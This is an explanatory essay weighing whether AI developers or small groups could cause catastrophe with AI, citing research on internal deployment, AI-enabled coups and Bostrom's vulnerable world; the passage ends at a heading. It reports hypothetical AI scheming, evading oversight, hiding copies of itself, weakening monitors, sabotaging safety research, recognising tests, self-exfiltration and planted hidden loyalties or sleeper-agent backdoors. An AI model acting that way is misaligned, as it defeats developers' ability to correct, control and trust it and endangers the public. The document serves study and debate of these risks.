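# Whether AI companies could destroy the world, and whether non-state actors could do so with AI

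## What the dispute is about

People who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe disagree about who would cause it. Some think that only the few companies able to build the most powerful systems could destroy the world, perhaps by accident. Others expect AI to enable terrorists, cults and lone attackers to carry out mass killings. Sceptics think both fears are exaggerated.

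An AI developer, or AI company, is a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable models. A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government, such as a terrorist organisation, a cult, a criminal gang or an individual acting alone. AI companies also fit this definition, but people in this debate treat them as a separate category.

The dispute mixes together the questions of who could cause harm, how large the harm would be, and when it would come. One person may believe that a lone attacker will use AI to kill thousands of people within two years, but that no lone attacker could ever cause human extinction. Another may believe that an AI company will kill everyone in 2040, but that today's chatbots are useless to terrorists. These two people could argue even though their beliefs don't contradict each other.

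### Three scales of harm

A mass-casualty attack kills dozens to many thousands of people, but society survives. A global catastrophe kills millions of people or more across many countries. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Only an existential catastrophe would destroy the world in the strict sense. Published definitions are similar. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines catastrophic risk as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset of it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also counts a collapse of civilisation as existential if it is too severe for recovery.

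Mass-casualty attacks and human extinction differ in more than the number of deaths. Survivors of an attack, even a terrible one, can investigate it and change the rules, but extinction would leave no one to do so. The evidence also differs, because history contains many such attacks but no case of human extinction.

Most accounts of how AI could end the world involve loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot correct or stop it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that this is hard to study because researchers could observe it fully only after it had happened. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how smaller wars might increase several dangers from AI, rates its hypothesis about loss of control as its most speculative, with less evidence than its hypothesis about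 catastrophic terrorism.

People use evidence of smaller disasters to argue about extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a worldwide ban on building superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), does this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He writes that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, misused or out of control, could have taken down the US power grid, but concedes that current AIs "are not deadly on that scale", meaning extinction. The grid example is good evidence that AI companies already have something dangerous, but much weaker evidence that a later system would kill everyone, since engineers can repair a grid.

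Sceptics also draw on the history of other technologies. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses speakers' arguments premise by premise, including those of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. He reasons that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, so they will follow this one. But people survived every case in that history, and his opponents dispute whether the pattern holds for a failure with no survivors.

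*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns against "crying wolf". If people loosely apply the term "loss of control" to lesser incidents, the public may conclude that actual loss of control is remote and speculative.

### What a model is, and why the strongest ones need so many chips

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists of an enormous list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights. A computer feeds the model a stretch of text, the model outputs odds for the next word, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This is repeated across trillions of words, and later stages of training adjust the weights in a similar way to favor good answers and completed tasks. As Yudkowsky describes it, humans write only the code that adjusts the "hundreds of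 billions of inscrutable numbers". No engineer picks the individual weights, which is one reason a developer cannot simply read off what the model will do.

Running a model is simpler. The weights stay fixed, the user's text goes in, and the next word comes out, over and over.

Both jobs use compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP spent on training is the usual measure of training compute. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six FLOP per weight for each word of text (strictly, each word fragment), and running at about two. Take an invented model with 500 billion weights and 15 trillion words of training text:

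6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take more than 3,500 years to do this. Twenty thousand such chips would take about nine weeks, if the run worked the first time.

The finished model, however, is a file that fits on a portable drive, at one terabyte with two bytes per weight. Running it takes enough chips to hold the file in memory, perhaps a dozen. Anyone who has the weights and the chips can run the model, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

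That difference in cost explains why so few organisations train the strongest models. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) puts the AI investment of the Chinese firms Alibaba and ByteDance at tens of billions a year. Yudkowsky calls chips the limiting resource for the whole industry, since buyers want more of them than the chip designer Nvidia has available. This is why there is interest in compute controls, which are rules on who may own, buy, rent or use large amounts of AI compute, and for what. Better methods work against these controls by improving algorithmic efficiency, which means that reaching a given capability takes less and less compute.

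Someone who steals a model's weights still lacks the developer's computing power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a sufficiently powerful model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A dozen chips would run a small team of copies. The weights are therefore enough if the danger comes from one brilliant adviser, but the attacker also needs a data centre if it comes from an artificial workforce the size of a country's.

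### Four ways to get a dangerous model

An actor can train a model, rent access to one, download one or steal one.

Someone who rents a model pays the developer and sends requests over the internet. The weights stay on the developer's machines, so the developer can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns and close the account. Users sometimes get around the refusals with "jailbreaks", which are requests worded to evade the safeguards.

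People can download only open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Nobody can then recall the copies or see what people do with them, and a user with some skill can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Someone who steals a model's weights has the same freedom, even though the developer meant to keep them private. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists unauthorised access by both state and non-state actors among the risks of the most advanced models.

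| | Train | Rent | Download | Steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | Yes | Yes, from rivals | Yes | Conceivable, at great legal risk |
| State | Yes, with enough money, chips and engineers | Yes, through a front company if need be | Yes | Yes, with a capable intelligence service |
| Rich cult | Only models well short of the strongest | Yes, until the developer notices | Yes, and it can buy the chips | Perhaps, with a member on the developer's staff |
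| Lone attacker | No, beyond small models | Yes, until the developer notices | Yes, on rented chips for the largest | Very unlikely, except as an employee |

A cult or lone attacker depends almost entirely on what developers sell, publish or fail to guard. This makes it hard to separate the danger posed by companies from the danger posed by non-state actors, because a company may supply what an attacker needs without taking part in the attack.

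Another question is how much uplift AI gives an attacker, or how much more a person can do with it than with other available tools, such as internet search. A chatbot that recites a textbook provides almost none. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces one developer's test for deciding which risks to address. One requirement is that the outcome be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about with existing tools at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker. A state can already make biological weapons, but such a weapon would still count as net new if AI enabled a lone attacker to make one.

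All four routes assume that a person wants the model. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* adds a case that needs no such person, in which a rogue AI is a new class of threat actor alongside states and non-state groups. It cites research on the potential of models to copy out their own weights and run themselves on rented machines. In that case, the developer is both the source of the rogue AI and its first victim.

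### Where people stand

The first view is that the danger comes from the developers, because only a superintelligence could end humanity and only an organisation with a vast number of chips could build one. The second is that the danger spreads, because AI will give small groups destructive skills that once required a state or a rare expert. The third is that both dangers are overstated, because AI is an ordinary technology that will change society over decades while people and organisations stay in charge of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes this third view and rejects the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent.

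The first two views are compatible, and some people hold both. Amodei worries separately about AI systems acting on their own, terrorists misusing them, and a dictator or rogue company using them to seize power. He thinks AI capable of posing these dangers could be one or two years away, or much further. Doubts about these dangers also vary in strength. A Lawfare review of the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares finds the case that AI would cause extinction unproven rather than false, because it depends on three open questions.

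Experts disagree on these questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk on which they claimed expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030.

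The average participant estimated a 21% chance that "weapons and cyberattacks", meaning people deliberately using AI to do harm, would lead to a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as they were. The estimate was 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", which includes misuse, disobedient systems and accidents, and about 17% for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the category closest to loss of control. With cost-effective precautions, the estimates fell to 12%, 12% and 9%. More participants (26.8%) put weapons and cyberattacks among their three greatest worries than any other category.

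This narrow lead cannot be read as support for those who worry about misuse, because "weapons and cyberattacks" covers national weapons programmes as well as lone attackers, and the rating doesn't show which the experts had in mind. The survey's "one in five" is also not the chance of AI destroying the world, because "catastrophic" covered anything from a million deaths or a $100 billion financial loss to a threat to humanity's existence. Estimates are much lower when the threshold is higher. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Some of that gap reflects the people asked, since specialists in a danger tend to give higher odds of disaster than practised forecasters do, and some of the specialists surveyed had volunteered.

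Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people give for their views rather than the odds they assign. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series popular with AI researchers, and used several language models to break each guest's case into premises: definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. They then compared optimists with pessimists in pairs and looked for the underlying points on which the two could not both be right. On existential risk, 40% of those points were claims about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, 19% were present facts and 11% were values. Present facts made up nearly 39% of everything the two sides said. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and language models did the sorting, although two human reviewers who checked 200 of the extracted arguments had no reservations about 196.

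LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable, for example, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether capability will increase gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and about whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from one bad one. Time and experiments could in principle change either man's mind on the first question, but the second is harder to test safely.

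LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, and he finds this reassuring because no single actor could then keep a decisive lead. Someone worried about terrorists can accept the same forecast and find it alarming. People who agree on how fast AI will spread could therefore still disagree about who is dangerous, because that also depends on whether defenders who receive the same tools can use them in time.

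## The view that the danger lies with the developers

People who think the developers are the main danger can accept that AI will help terrorists kill, but they expect only a superintelligence to end humanity's control over its future. They see this happening either through a loss of control, in which a company builds a system that stops obeying it, or through a seizure of power, in which whoever gives orders to a perfectly obedient system uses it to take over. A method that made AI perfectly obedient would prevent the loss of control but make the seizure of power easier.

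### How a company could lose control of its own system

Good AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a developer has an obvious use for a model that can do part of their work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines what could happen next. The report is from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and covers internal deployment, meaning the use of a system only inside the company that made it.

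They expect the strongest systems to be used first, and perhaps only, inside AI companies. Selling access to a model brings in revenue, but it also lets rivals use the model. If AI can expand a staff of a few hundred researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, keeping the model may be worth more than selling it. The evidence that companies already think this way is thin, as Stix and colleagues concede. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. It finished its synthetic speech tool, Voice Engine, in late 2022 and made it public only in early 2024, apparently out of caution. These delays show how far behind outsiders can be, but they aren't evidence that a company kept its best system to itself to win a race.

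The internal model may also be less restrained than the one customers get. Researchers commonly work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. A model that does research also needs chips for experiments, the company's code and permission to change that code, none of which a customer's chatbot needs. In the worst case, it could edit the training of its own successor or the software that monitors it. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence about what access companies give their internal models, so this account of their access is inferred from what the research seems to require.

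Now suppose that the model does speed up research. The company gets a better model sooner, puts that one to work on research, and gets the next one sooner still. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with algorithmic efficiency. They start from an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a threefold gain, and they imagine that AI researchers raise the yearly gain to ninefold. After *t* years the total gain is 9ᵗ instead of 3ᵗ. The time it takes to make one ordinary year's progress is then given by

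9ᵗ = 3, so t = ½

which is six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but that isn't quite right. The yearly factor triples, but nine is three squared, so the pace only doubles. A true tripling of the pace would give 27ᵗ, and a year's progress would take four months.

An explosion requires each new model to speed up research by more than the last one did, so a steady doubling, though fast, doesn't qualify. If the first new generation took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the whole endless series (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …) would take a year. Real research would run into limits before that, because experiments need time on chips and the easy improvements tend to come first. Whether an explosion happens depends on whether the AI's growing help outweighs the growing difficulty. Stix and colleagues cite models of research in which faster-than-exponential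 growth is plausible, but nobody has observed it happening.

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and speeding up work on the company's next models. He thought one generation of AI might be building the next on its own within one or two years. He can observe this work from the inside, but he also has an interest in promoting his company.

Outsiders might notice very little of this, because better methods don't require a new data centre. A government that watched chip purchases and electricity use could miss it entirely.

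#### Checking what the new system will do

The company now has a system far stronger than the ones its staff understood, and it needs to know what that system will do. Here, a system has a "goal" only in the sense that it keeps steering towards some outcome. Training can produce the wrong goal. Its designers may reward something they didn't intend to, or the system may behave well in training but differently in circumstances that the training never covered. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals depart from what its developers intended.

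The instrumental convergence hypothesis is one argument that misaligned systems will tend to grab power. Computing power, information and freedom from interruption help with almost any large task, so a system trained to do large tasks well may learn to acquire them and to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't hate anyone or fear death. A misaligned system would also be better able to pursue its goals if nobody noticed the misalignment. Stix and colleagues call it "scheming" when a system pursues such goals covertly while appearing to obey. By 2025, researchers had seen clumsy versions of this in controlled experiments.

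Nobody can determine a model's goals from its weights, so developers mostly test its behaviour, which only works if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Amodei reports two findings that undermine this assumption. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, could tell that it was being tested during some of its safety checks before release. And when Anthropic's researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it treated a situation as real, its behaviour got worse. These findings are good evidence that passing a safety test means less than it appears to, but they are not evidence that either model was hiding a plan.

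Rapid development makes models harder to check. A company that gets a better research model every few weeks may replace each one before anybody has finished examining it. It may also use AI to do the examining, in which case the staff are relying on one system they don't understand to check another.

#### Failing to stop it

Stix and colleagues describe an example in which a company tells a system to improve AI research. At first it cuts the cost of training to a third, as everyone hoped, and the staff give it more computing power and less supervision. Then it meets obstacles, such as lengthy ethics reviews, legal worries and people who want to change its instructions. Working around these obstacles gets more research done, so the training process rewards it, and after enough repetitions the system habitually gathers resources and evades oversight.

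The AI might hide copies of itself, take over administrator accounts in the data centres, weaken the monitoring software, or sabotage safety research that would expose it. By the time anyone notices, millions of copies could be running across the company and its business partners, and staff may no longer be able to shut them down.

Losing a company to AI would not by itself mean losing the world. To explain how one could lead to the other, Amodei compares AI to a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking ten times as fast as we do. He thinks such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. The AIs would have no bodies, but they could take control of existing robots, design new ones, or get people to act for them, as many people already do for someone they have never met. Yudkowsky gives armies of flying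 drones as an illustration and mentions more dangerous technologies without explaining them. Neither man describes this step in nearly as much detail as Stix and colleagues describe events inside the company, and critics doubt that intelligence turns into physical power so easily.

### Whether a more careful company would help

Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that no company could control a superintelligence with anything like present knowledge. Engineers usually learn to control a new kind of machine by watching early versions fail. He expects some of the methods that worked on weaker AI to fail on a much stronger one, and he thinks the system might give no sign of trouble until it was ready to act, when it might be too late to try again. He is also scathing about the developers. Elon Musk's stated plan for his company's model, Grok, is to build a superintelligence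 that values truth and will therefore keep humans alive because they are useful for producing it. Yudkowsky thinks the lack of an outcry from AI scientists at this plan shows how immature the field is.

If no company can do it safely, removing one of them doesn't help much. Yudkowsky says that if Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google abandoned AI research, its researchers would leave for other firms, and other companies would buy the chips, which are already in short supply. No individual matters much either, because if one researcher doesn't find the next improvement, another will find a different one a few months later. Shutting down 5% of AI research, he says, wouldn't save 5% of the people: "We end up 100% dead after slightly more time." He therefore wants an international treaty covering the chips, and thinks attacks on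 companies or their executives are useless as well as wrong.

The economics seem right as long as chips are scarce. But the conclusion also depends on the assumption that it doesn't matter which company builds superintelligence first. That would be true if nobody could control a superintelligence. If the problem is hard but solvable, a few extra months could matter a lot, and so could the character of the leading company. Amodei thinks it is solvable, though he worries that the least responsible developers could endanger everyone even if the best ones behave well.

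Amodei also rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power. He says the argument for this claim assumes that an AI pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models are messier than that. Models absorb a range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later training brings some of these forward. He finds this only partly comforting, because some of those characters could be paranoid or violent. A model might also take a moral idea to an extreme and decide, for example, that humanity deserves to die for the way it treats animals. He claims only that an intelligent, persistent and hard-to-control system has some real chance of going badly wrong.

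Even a small chance of disaster with each new generation of system is enough to support the loss-of-control case. If the chance were 2% (an invented figure) and independent for each generation, the chance of at least one disaster over twenty generations would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. In reality the chances wouldn't be independent. Amodei points out that developers share many of their training methods, so their systems might fail in the same way at the same time. This means fewer separate chances of disaster, but it also weakens LeCun's hope that well-behaved AIs would contain a bad one.

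So the case needs four premises:

1. AI becomes good enough at AI research that each gain leads to further large gains, or people reach superintelligence in some other way.
2. The resulting system has goals that lead it to resist correction.
3. The developer's tests and monitoring don't reveal this in time.
4. The system can overpower everyone else, including other companies with strong AI of their own.

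The evidence is weaker for the later premises. AI already does part of the research, and models in laboratory tests have shown some of the behaviour described in the second and third premises, though not on the scale required. The fourth premise is an extrapolation. Yudkowsky would say that waiting for direct evidence of it is a bad plan, and if the other three are true, it's hard to disagree.

### How people could seize power with an obedient system

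The other version doesn't require the AI to rebel. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies how very advanced AI could change society, begins with the fact that dictators depend on other people to carry the guns, run the ministries and keep the factories going. If enough of those people refuse, the regime is in trouble. Established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

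AI that could do all of those jobs would remove the need for anyone's consent. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading developer might be able to run one to ten billion copies of such an AI, each working about five times as many hours as a person, for the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. This relies on the big assumption that AI will by then get as much out of each computing operation as a human brain does. But the argument would hold even if the figure were a thousand times smaller, because five million workers who never tire or refuse an order would still give one person extraordinary power.

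The simplest way to abuse such a workforce is to make it openly loyal to one leader. This could happen through decisions that would not look like part of a plot at the time. An army in a hurry might buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. An AI company might train its systems to follow any legal instruction from management, after deciding that stricter ethical rules would slow down the work.

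Loyalty could also be secret. If the AI systems that do a company's research obey only its chief executive, he could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, and have that generation pass it on. Years later the company's systems might be designing weapons for the army with the same loyalty built in. The army would test the weapons first, but the testers might have weaker AI than the company, or might not get to see how it trained its models. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a cue triggers different behaviour. Forethought acknowledges that in 2025 this sort of deception was basic and easy to discover, and that planting it in a prominent model without colleagues noticing would have been very difficult. But in this scenario AI has replaced those colleagues, which removes the main obstacle.

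xAI, Musk's AI company, provides a small real example. According to Stix and colleagues, press reports claimed that Grok 3 was at one point under standing instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer seemed to confirm it. A plain-text instruction is very different from a loyalty hidden in the weights, and this one was discovered. Still, someone at xAI had apparently biased a widely used model in favour of two people, one of them the company's owner.

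Finally, a few people might have capabilities that nobody else has. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and access within each developer to narrow too. Companies will have good reasons to keep superhuman hacking or weapons design away from the public and most of their own staff, but those restrictions may not bind the chief executive.

Someone with that kind of access could hack an army's robots or build a private force. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research, then its other work, and builds up a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build thousands of tiny drones to neutralise key officials. Such a force wouldn't have to defeat a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of it, and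 more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

#### Company bosses and presidents

Forethought's paper identifies the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as likely plotters. A president can demand personally loyal military robots more easily than a chief executive can get secretly disloyal ones past the army. The paper therefore supports the slightly different view that the danger lies with whoever commands the developers' best systems, who could be a politician.

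A government that feared terrorists or rival states might adopt a popular proposal and merge the leading developers into a single secure national project. Forethought thinks this could make models harder to steal and reduce the pressure to race. But it would also leave no independent developer able to check the project's systems for secret loyalties, and nobody else with AI strong enough to resist a coup.

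Amodei worries about both governments and AI companies. In a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warns about authoritarian governments and then writes that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". He admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he cites as precedents the East India Company, which took on many of the functions of a state, and the American companies of the Gilded Age in the late nineteenth century. He concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have complete charge of powerful AI, and that AI companies need more internal checks than ordinary firms do. His example is Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Forethought's argument suggests that such a body would struggle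 to stop a chief executive who had a loyal AI workforce, unless it had strong AI of its own.

#### Why this counts as an existential catastrophe

A dictator who leaves people alive hasn't caused extinction. People who put such a dictatorship in the same class as extinction usually do so because the dictatorship might never end.

Ordinary tyrannies end when the ruler dies, the generals change sides, the workers strike, or a foreign army arrives. Forethought argues that AI could stop any of these from ending a regime. Machines could do the strikers' jobs and replace the generals. AI systems could pursue the ruler's goals indefinitely, even after the ruler's death. A country far enough ahead in AI could also dominate every other country, leaving none able to intervene. People might live comfortably under such a regime, but neither they nor their descendants would be able to change it.

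A coup would be an existential catastrophe only if all of those conditions held. A coup that captured one country and collapsed after thirty years would be a disaster but not an existential one, and most of the coups in Forethought's scenarios could turn out that way.

The seizure-of-power case requires AI that beats the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and probably robots that can replace soldiers and workers. It also requires a group that wants to seize power and either has much better AI than anyone who might stop it or controls AI that already runs the army. Many people in history have wanted absolute power, so this case, unlike the loss-of-control case, doesn't depend on guesses about the motives of an unfamiliar kind of mind. The AI would only have to seem obedient. Forethought notes that plotters might succeed with systems that were secretly misaligned, and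 rule until those systems removed them.

This view is weakest in its assumption that one project would have a large lead. If several companies and governments have AI of similar strength, each has a reason and the means to stop the others. Forethought thinks a serious risk would remain, but agrees that it would be much lower than with a single project in the lead.

### Whether only the developers could destroy the world

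Even if both versions are right, they show only that developers could destroy the world. To show that nobody else could, one has to argue that destroying the world takes a superintelligence, that only the developers can build one, and that nobody else will obtain it once it is built.

Forethought's paper already casts doubt on the need for superintelligence, because some of its scenarios are fairly conventional. In one, a group of officers hacks the AI adviser that most of the army relies on and has it tell everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded. This requires excellent hacking and an army that trusts its software too much, but not a machine that outperforms humans at everything. The plotters also don't work for an AI company.

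Weaker systems could also be dangerous in the hands of small groups, and Yudkowsky himself supplies the most striking example. He calls Claude Mythos a "state-level actor" in terms of the harm it could theoretically have done, because it could find critical flaws in every operating system and browser and could have exploited them through ten thousand simultaneous lines of attack. Nobody thinks Mythos is a superintelligence, so if a model at that level can do a state's worth of damage, anyone who gets hold of one is dangerous. But a country could recover from the damage he has in mind, such as a failed power grid. Amodei fears worse from biological attacks. In the passages that Axios quotes, he describes casualties "potentially in the millions or more", which would be a global catastrophe. To establish an existential risk, somebody would have to show that a small group could make a weapon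 that left no one able to recover.

Theft could also end the developers' monopoly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, told Rodriguez it was "quite plausible" that China might steal the weights of a leading American model. He said security staff at the companies had told him their companies were probably already compromised. This is second-hand, but the staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own failure. Stix and colleagues list other possible thieves, including rival companies, rogue employees and terrorist groups.

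In the seizure-of-power version, theft mostly adds other states to the actors who might seize power, because a stolen model comes without the data centre needed to run an artificial workforce. One exception from Stix and colleagues' list is an intruder who runs hidden jobs on the developer's own machines and so steals the computing power along with the model. In the loss-of-control version, a thief only has to switch the model on. If a system is likely to escape from a company with hundreds of safety staff, it's even more likely to escape from a gang that has none.

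Defenders of the strong claim can reasonably reply that the first superintelligence may kill everyone or give its owner permanent control of the world. Nobody else would then have the chance to do either, so it would hardly matter who could steal or copy it afterwards. But a thief could act earlier, by stealing a model that is good at AI research and continuing the work elsewhere. That again takes a lot of chips, which is why Yudkowsky can worry about North Korea, which is not an AI company, building a secret data centre with stolen ones.

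The strong claim applies to whoever has enough chips, and the number needed is falling. If efficiency triples each year, which Stix and colleagues take as normal, a training run that needs 20,000 chips today would need about 80 in five years (20,000 ÷ 3⁵) to produce an equally capable model. So if the first developer to build a superintelligence neither loses control of it nor uses it to stop everyone else, many more people could eventually build one.

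## The view that the danger spreads to small groups

If thousands of people could cause a catastrophe, the worst of them would matter more than the average. So far even the worst have killed very few people with biological weapons. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should first ask why terrorism of any kind is so rare. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it and are busy with other things. The few who do want to commit it rarely have the training and equipment to make a biological weapon.

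Supporters of the second view expect AI to close this gap between motive and skill by giving the skill to people who already have the motive.

### How AI could join motive to skill

In making this case, Amodei assumes that developers have solved the problem of control, so AI does what its users ask, and that anyone can rent it. Someone able to release a plague today is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. Few such people want to kill strangers for no benefit. A disturbed loner might want to, and could carry out a school shooting, but he lacks the skill to release a plague. Amodei suspects that skill and motive are negatively correlated, because people disciplined enough to get through years of scientific training don't often want to commit mass murder.

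AI could break this pattern because, as he puts it, "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He compares the help to technical support, in which a patient expert stays with a beginner for weeks or months and works out why each attempt fails. This worries him more than a chatbot revealing some secret fact. AI might also help people who already have the expertise do something worse than they could alone.

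Exceptions to the pattern include Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. There is also evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to weaken Amodei's argument. He replies that if an attack takes skill, the people who succeed at it will be skilled, whether or not most people who want to try it are. That is a fair reply, but it also means that we can learn almost nothing from past bioterrorists about how many unskilled people would do the same if they could.

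Amodei takes this idea from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years earlier that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let individuals cause mass destruction without large facilities or rare materials. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Amodei had been warning about AI and biological weapons for years before this essay. The catastrophe Joy warned about hasn't happened. His defenders can argue that the work still takes too much expertise, while doubters can argue that something else is holding people back.

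The number of trained biologists gives a rough idea of how rare the motive is. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, according to Transformer, yet the anthrax letters, which killed five people, are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. With 10,000 graduates a year, 25 years of graduates would total 250,000 people, qualified for about 12 years on average. That is roughly three million person-years of opportunity, in which there has been one deadly attack. If AI gave the same ability to 100 million people, and the motive were just as rare among them, there would be about 30 attacks a year.

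Both parts of that estimate are uncertain. Most of those graduates couldn't make a weapon, so the rate among people who could is higher. An amateur with an AI would still need a laboratory, materials and a lot of patience, so 100 million is probably far too many. The anthrax letters were also very different from a pandemic.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that bad actors might not use such help even if they had it. Biological attacks may infect the attacker, can't easily single out a particular victim, don't suit the military fantasies of many violent people and would take months of work. Mass murderers also tend to copy each other. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, though Amodei sees no change in technology that would explain the shift. Biological attacks may therefore never become common. He considers this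 weak protection, because fashions change and because some terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, will spend a long time preparing. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but that the risk becomes serious over a few years and millions of people.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which making a nuclear weapon took only some glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce.

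In that world, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, the dismissed physicists will try to guess the reason, and some will succeed. The police can seize glass and batteries, but people will hide some. In his optimistic version, Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen to destroy many cities. In his pessimistic version, law and order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

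Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey rather than black only because, by luck, they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

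Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the world as it is now, states can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop a small group from doing something illegal, and no institution can reliably get states to cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now more than 1.2 billion people, or something equally bad, such as world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

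A more destructive weapon can devastate civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb in a year, terrorism would get much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend the year making a disease that would kill billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

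Bostrom's argument applies to small groups because of the "apocalyptic residual", his term for people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. If a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, a large enough population will contain hundreds who do. The threat of prison won't deter them if they don't mind being caught.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. The story of the easy bomb is good evidence that civilisation has no general defence against such a discovery, but not that there is such a discovery to be made.

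Measures to stop small groups from destroying the world could also be dangerous. To show what full protection might involve, Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck, software monitors the recordings, and officers step in when someone does something suspicious. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks, but one is that such a system could help make a dictatorship permanent. Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

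### Why aligned AI might not remove the danger

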